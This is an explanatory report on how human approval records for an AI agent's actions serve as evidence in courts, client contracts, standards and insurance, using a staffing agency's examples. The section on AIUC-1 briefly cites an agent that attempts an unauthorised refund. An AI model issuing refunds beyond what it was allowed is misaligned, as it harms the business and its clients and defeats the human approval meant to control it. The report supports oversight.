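The careful record shows that a person with authority had the application open for 3 minutes and 40 seconds, moved it up five places and gave a reason that day. This weakens the claim that the tool alone decided, but it doesn't prove that the decision was right. The clinic may not have needed anyone who already knew the software, or a man on the shortlist may never have used it either. The reason may also give the applicant a new argument, because if the clinic introduced the software in 2024, people at home with children that year had less chance to learn it. The agency would then have to show that the requirement was appropriate and necessary.

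The two-second record is worse for the agency than no record, because it contradicts the handbook and shows that no person considered her application. Cigna's timing data showed much the same about its denials. She can use the record in a complaint under Article 22 of the GDPR, and a market surveillance authority can use it to show that the agency ignored the vendor's instructions to review each shortlist. Deleting it after she complains would not help, since a court may hold the deletion against the agency. To avoid this, the agency would have had to give the recruiter time to read in March 2028.

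### How courts weigh electronic records

Judges in most EU countries can decide how much weight to give a piece of evidence. The eIDAS rule on admitting timestamps also covers electronic documents, but judges don't have to believe either, apart from special cases such as qualified timestamps. The agency should expect questions about who wrote the record, when, and who could have changed it. The careful record would be more convincing if the clinic's mailbox showed that the shortlist arrived at 11:32.

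Britain's Post Office scandal shows what can happen when courts don't ask for evidence that computer records are reliable. Prosecutors relied on data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, to convict hundreds of branch operators of theft and false accounting. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the defendants had little access to such evidence. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. It also found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could change branch data remotely, so a log of who had altered the accounts would have been more useful to the defendants than the accounts themselves.

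A court can also order a firm to produce a record that the firm made for another purpose. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (C-268/21, 2023), a Swedish builder and its client disagreed about hours worked, much like the agency and the warehouse. The client asked for the builder's electronic staff register, which the builder kept for tax inspections. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR applies to such an order, and that the national court must weigh the workers' interests against the need for the evidence. The national court can limit what the other side sees, for example by replacing names with codes. If the warehouse client sued over the remaining €600, a judge could likewise order the agency to produce the approval record for the March credit note, including Lind's remark about the "good client".

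## What clients and insurers ask for

A client or an insurer can obtain an approval record without going to court if the agency has agreed to supply it. Many websites say that both already insist on such records, but much of this advice comes from companies that sell logging software, certificates or insurance. Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't mention tamper-evident records, but AgentLair (2026), a company blog, argues that it implicitly requires them and that underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, need them. The contracts and standards that clients and insurers can cite mostly require less than a full approval record.

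### The EU's model clauses for public buyers

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a template for public bodies that buy AI systems. A town hall that bought the agency's ranking tool could attach them to its contract with the vendor. They are not binding, as Inside Privacy notes, and a lighter version exists for systems that aren't high-risk. Both versions cover automatic logging and human oversight, according to IAPP.

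The logging clause largely follows the first two paragraphs of Article 12 but has stricter rules on keeping logs. The supplier must keep any logs it controls for the whole contract and then hand them to the buyer. Under a four-year contract, the supplier would have to keep the first month's logs for almost four years, whereas the AI Act's minimum is six months.

The oversight clause repeats the abilities listed in Article 14, such as overriding an output or stopping the system. It doesn't require anyone to review each output or record who reviewed it. The template requires signatures only on test reports, which the responsible people must also date. This is partly because the clauses bind the supplier, while the people who approve rankings work for the buyer. An optional annex lets the buyer describe the oversight measures it wants, and a town hall could use it to require a tool that stores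 each approver's name and decision.

The audit clause would give the buyer more evidence than the logging clause. Once a year, or after a substantial modification, the buyer may inspect the supplier's premises, interview its staff and publish the conclusions. The buyer pays the auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit finds a breach. If the agency accepted similar terms from a large client, an auditor could ask Eva Lind how she approves credit notes and compare her answer with the records.

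### The surveyors' standard

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a London-based professional body, comes closer to requiring an approval record. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), took effect on 9 March 2026 and binds members and regulated firms worldwide. It applies when an AI output has a material impact on a surveying service, for example when a surveyor relies on an AI summary of documents to write a report.

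The surveyor must then decide whether the output is reliable and put the decision in writing. The document has to state:

- any relevant assumptions
- the main concerns about reliability, with the reason for each
- whether anything could reduce those concerns
- how they affect the output's overall reliability, and whether it can reasonably serve its purpose.

A qualified, named surveyor must prepare this decision or supervise its preparation, and accept responsibility for using the output. If an AI tool summarises an 80-page warehouse lease, the surveyor might write that the tool couldn't read two scanned pages, that she read those herself, and that the summary is good enough for a valuation. Her client would learn far more from this than from the word "approved".

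Pullinger and Rowlands don't require a date on the decision or say how long the firm must keep it. A firm should add both. Without a date, it can't show that the surveyor assessed the summary before she sent the report. They make an exception for automated or high-volume work, where the firm checks random samples at regular intervals. A lender that orders 5,000 automated valuations therefore can't expect a named surveyor's decision on each one, although the firm remains accountable for all of them.

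The standard also requires firms to tell clients in writing, before using AI with a material impact, when and why they will use it. If a client asks, firms must provide written information about their decisions on reliability. The terms of engagement must explain how a client can contest the use of AI or seek redress, and must state the extent of the firm's professional indemnity cover for AI if that information is available. This insurance pays for losses caused by mistakes in professional work. The law firm CMS expects the new rules to matter to the insurers and brokers who provide it (*RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors*, 2026).

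### Law firms' clients and supplier questionnaires

Large companies often set rules for their law firms in documents called outside counsel guidelines. These can require a firm to get consent before it uses generative AI, or to have a lawyer check the output. Most are confidential, so general claims about what clients demand are hard to verify, and a firm has to read its own clients' guidelines to know what they require.

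Supplier questionnaires vary in the same way, and some buyers accept a security certificate instead of many of the answers. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, requires an AI system to log the exact input and output, the date and time of the input, the user account, the origin of the request and the model version. The user account may not be the approver's, so a log of the March credit note could meet this requirement without naming Lind.

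| Text | Human review | Named reviewer | Date | Retained record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's model clauses | The system must make oversight possible | No | On test reports | Automatic logs, for the length of the contract |
| RICS standard | Yes, with samples for high-volume work | Yes | Not for the decision on reliability | Written decision, with no set period |
| HITRUST requirement | No | No, only the user account | Date and time of the input | Logs, for as long as the organisation's own policy says |

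The agency's clients can ask for more than any of these texts require, so it has to be careful what it promises. Once the agency has sorted its AI's 400 daily actions by risk, 340 of them (85%) go ahead without prior approval, so a sales brochure that said "a person reviews everything our AI does" would be wrong about those actions. The agency could instead promise that a named recruiter approves every shortlist before a client receives it. That promise is narrower, but the agency can keep it and prove that it did.

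### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In December 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte signed a contract worth about A$440,000 with Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The resulting report cited academic papers that didn't exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported. Christopher Rudge, an academic, spotted the errors, and Deloitte admitted that it had used generative AI. According to Willison (2025), a corrected version dated 26 September 2025 replaced the original of 4 July.

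Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract's value, a department spokesperson told CFO Dive. The correction note, which Region quotes, says that the changes don't affect the report's findings or recommendations. But Rudge suggested that the original claims had lacked solid evidence, according to SightsIn Plus.

According to the same article, human experts had reviewed the final document. If so, an approval record with the entry "reviewed by a partner, 3 July" would have changed nothing, because someone can read all of a well-written report without noticing that a footnote cites a nonexistent source.

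A record with one line per reference, showing who had opened the source and found the cited passage, could have caught the errors before delivery, because a checker would have been unable to open the papers that didn't exist. At two minutes each, checking 100 references takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is little work for a contract of this size. After the errors came to light, the department could also have used the record to see whether Deloitte had skipped the check or done it badly, which might have affected the size of the refund.

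But the record would not have shown whether the report's recommendations were sound. A hurried reviewer might also mark a citation as checked when the paper is real but does not support the sentence citing it. The department would not have learned from an internal record that Deloitte was using AI. That would have required a duty to disclose, like the one RICS places on surveyors.

### Exclusions for generative AI

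For an insurer, the agency's approval records can matter at three points: when the agency applies for cover, when the two sides agree the policy terms, and when the agency makes a claim. The policy terms have changed most visibly. Verisk, a US data company, owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording and is unrelated to the standards body with the same initials. From January 2026 it has offered three optional exclusions for US general liability policies, which Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes:

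| Form | Cover it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the separate cover for products and completed work |

All three define generative AI broadly, as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. The agency's agent clearly fits this definition. A ranking tool that produces only scores might not, depending on whether a score counts as a "response".

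The descriptions contain no exception for output that a person has approved. Suppose a US staffing agency's AI agent drafts an email telling a temporary worker that he needs no forklift certificate for a shift, a recruiter approves it, and the worker injures a warehouse visitor. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI whether or not the recruiter read the email. Her approval record might even help the insurer by proving that the agent wrote the sentence about the certificate. The record would help the agency if it showed that she had added that sentence herself.

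The March credit note would not be affected, because the dispute is only about money and general liability policies usually don't cover purely financial losses. Professional indemnity policies, which US insurers call errors and omissions cover, do cover them. The insurer Berkley has introduced what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for these policies. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion applies to the use and development of AI, a policyholder's failure to identify content from someone else's AI, and the policyholder's own AI policies and procedures. This wording is so broad that a firm can't restore its cover by reviewing carefully.

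It isn't clear how many insurers have adopted such exclusions. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the insurance start-up Testudo, predicted that 95% of carriers would use Verisk's forms immediately, but Testudo sells cover for the risks those forms exclude. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* says commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions. In July 2026, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but that some might prefer to charge extra for the risk. She also said no leading court case had yet shown how judges would interpret the exclusions.

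The forms are American, so an ordinary European policy won't contain them, although insurers outside the US often borrow ISO's wording. The agency should ask its broker whether its professional indemnity policy excludes AI, expressly includes it or doesn't mention it, which lawyers call "silent" cover. The law firm Fenwick compares this with cyber insurance, where insurers began with silent cover and later added exclusions and separate cyber policies.

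### Policies that cover AI expressly

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. According to Big "I", Testudo's policy covers a third party's financial loss from negligent errors in AI output, along with injury, property damage, defamation, infringement of intellectual property and accidental disclosure of protected information. The policy is aimed at companies that use a vendor's generative AI, and Testudo doesn't yet insure the developers. The reinsurer Munich Re and the specialist firm Armilla also offer AI cover.

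Testudo promises a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits", which weakens the claim that insurers insist on detailed logs. But an insurer that checks little before selling a policy has more to investigate after a loss, and the policyholder's answers on the application form matter more.

Suppose the agency has a professional indemnity policy that covers AI. Its agent confirms to a clinic that a temporary nurse's registration is valid, a recruiter approves the email, and the registration turns out to have expired. The clinic has to cancel a day of appointments and claims €20,000. The approval record would help the insurer with several questions:

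- Did the error come from the agent, from the recruiter's edit, or from a change after her approval?
- Did the agency follow the review procedure it had described when it applied?
- When did the agency first know of the problem? Many liability policies, including Testudo's, are "claims-made", which means they respond to claims made during the policy period, and they often require prompt notice.
- Can the insurer recover some of the money from someone else? If the agent sent different text from the text the recruiter had accepted, the insurer might pay the clinic and then pursue the vendor.

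The agency doesn't automatically lose its cover if the record shows that the recruiter was careless, since professional indemnity insurance is partly meant to cover negligence. A false description of the review procedure can put that cover at greater risk than carelessness does.

### When an answer about review is wrong

An application form might include the question "Does a member of staff approve every payment, credit or client email before your AI system issues it?" (This question is invented. Neither Big "I" nor Insurance Journal quotes any question or policy condition about human review.) In March 2026 the agency could truthfully have answered yes, because its rules required approval for every action. By the autumn, small credits and routine emails were going out without approval.

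The consequences depend on national law. Under the French Insurance Code, the applicant has to answer the insurer's questions accurately. If the agency deliberately gives a false answer that changes the insurer's view of the risk, the contract is void, even if the false answer had nothing to do with the loss (Article L113-8). If the agency made an honest mistake and the insurer discovers it after a loss, the insurer reduces the payment in proportion to the missing premium (Article L113-9):

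payment = covered loss × premium charged / premium that a correct answer would have required

If the agency paid €3,000 a year and would have paid €4,000 with a correct answer, it would receive three quarters of the clinic's €20,000, or €15,000, before any deductible. The code also gives policyholders 15 days to report new circumstances they learn of that increase the risk and make an earlier answer untrue. A decision to stop reviewing small credits could be such a circumstance, so whoever changes the approval policy should tell whoever handles the insurance.

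In July 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an Illinois company that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had falsely claimed on its application to use multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password, for remote and administrator access. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy the following month. An approval log could also expose a false answer about human review, because it would show every action that went out without a reviewer. The agency should compare its answers with the log before it signs the form.

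### AIUC-1 and insurance for agents

AIUC-1 is the standard most directly linked to insurance for AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Fortune (2025) described the company's goal at launch as building insurance, audits and certification for agents. AIUC publishes the standard's requirements and updates them regularly.

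AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the current text. Each requirement has controls that a company "should" put in place and others that it "may" add:

| Control | Status in AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| Log inputs, processing steps and outputs | Should |
| Restrict the agent to approved tools and cap its transactions | Should |
| Name a lead who approves important changes to the AI system | Should |
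| Require a person's approval for sensitive actions | May |
| Log those approvals | May |
| Make the log tamper-evident | May |

The third row is easy to confuse with the fourth. AIUC-1 calls for documented approval by an accountable person for changes such as a new model or a removed safety filter, but it doesn't call for a person to approve each credit note. In AIUC's example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, human approval is evidence only if the company has chosen it as an extra control. An agent could therefore be certified and still issue credits that nobody has approved.

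The optional control on logging approvals seems to be recent. An unofficial copy of an earlier release, myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, doesn't include it. Some descriptions of the standard are stricter than its text. According to AgentInsured, a certifiable agent must have written thresholds for when it passes an action to a person for confirmation, but the July 2026 text leaves human approval optional.

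ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to announce an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. It says its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, and its announcement doesn't mention approval records. Voice agents answer callers in real time, so nobody could approve each sentence beforehand. An insurer was evidently willing to rely on tests of the system's behaviour, at least for this kind of agent.

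A certificate has limits as evidence. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit. If the agency's vendor shows it a certificate, the agency should check whether the tests covered the version of the agent it uses and the connection to its accounting software.

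AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, that firms should keep records of human approvals and overrides and should treat a model's own account of its reasoning as unverified. AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in outside assurance.

None of these publications shows that an approval record has lowered a premium or decided a claim. The agency can ask its broker for two quotes, one with mandatory approval for larger credits and one without, but it shouldn't count on a discount when deciding whether the records are worth their cost.

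### Insurers' own use of AI

EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, issued its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) to national supervisors about the AI systems that insurers themselves use. The opinion applies existing insurance law to systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, and it adds no new requirements, according to the law firm William Fry. Its themes include record-keeping and human oversight, and GRC Report's *EIOPA Lays Out AI Governance Expectations for Insurance Sector* says that insurers should document the reasons for decisions.

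If the insurer's software recommended rejecting the agency's claim for the clinic's €20,000, the agency could cite the opinion when asking whether a person had reviewed the recommendation and what reasons the insurer had recorded. The opinion doesn't entitle the agency to see those records, and it gives an insurer no reason to demand the agency's approval logs.

### An evidence pack for the agency

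The agency can prepare most of the evidence before anyone asks for it. The client needs proof about one credit note, while the insurer needs to know how the agency usually works.

| Item | For the warehouse client | For the insurer | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rules | A statement that a member of staff had to approve every credit in March 2026 | The current rules, with the date of each change | For the client, the current €200 limit, which would show it how to avoid review |
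| Approval records | The record for ACT-5127 | A random sample, with codes in place of names | Other clients, job applicants and unrelated staff |
| Proof that the records are unchanged | The hash and an outside timestamp | The same for each record in the sample | The rest of the log |
| Test of the reviewers | Nothing | Planted errors caught (28 of 40, a range of about 55% to 82%), with the test's date | Results for individual reviewers |
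| Known gaps | Any gap that affects this credit note | The share of actions without prior approval, lost records and system failures | Details that would help an attacker |

The agency may prefer to withhold Lind's comment about the "good client" unless a court orders disclosure. If the approval service hashes each field separately with its own random salt, the agency can give the client the other fields and their salts, but only the hash of the comment. The client can then verify the fields it receives and see that one is missing. The agency should openly tell the client that it withheld a field.

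Codes alone may not hide the identities of other clients in the insurer's sample. An entry for "client 17, a children's clinic, €4,312.50" could identify the clinic to anyone who knows the local market, so the agency should describe the type of business in general terms and give the amount as a range.

The insurer should choose the sample itself from the accounting software's list of credit notes, because the approval service has no record of credits that skipped approval. The sample also has to be large enough. If the insurer picks 25 credit notes that needed approval and finds a matching approval record for each, up to 11% of all such credits could still lack one, at 95% confidence. With 60 credit notes and no gaps, the limit is about 5%.
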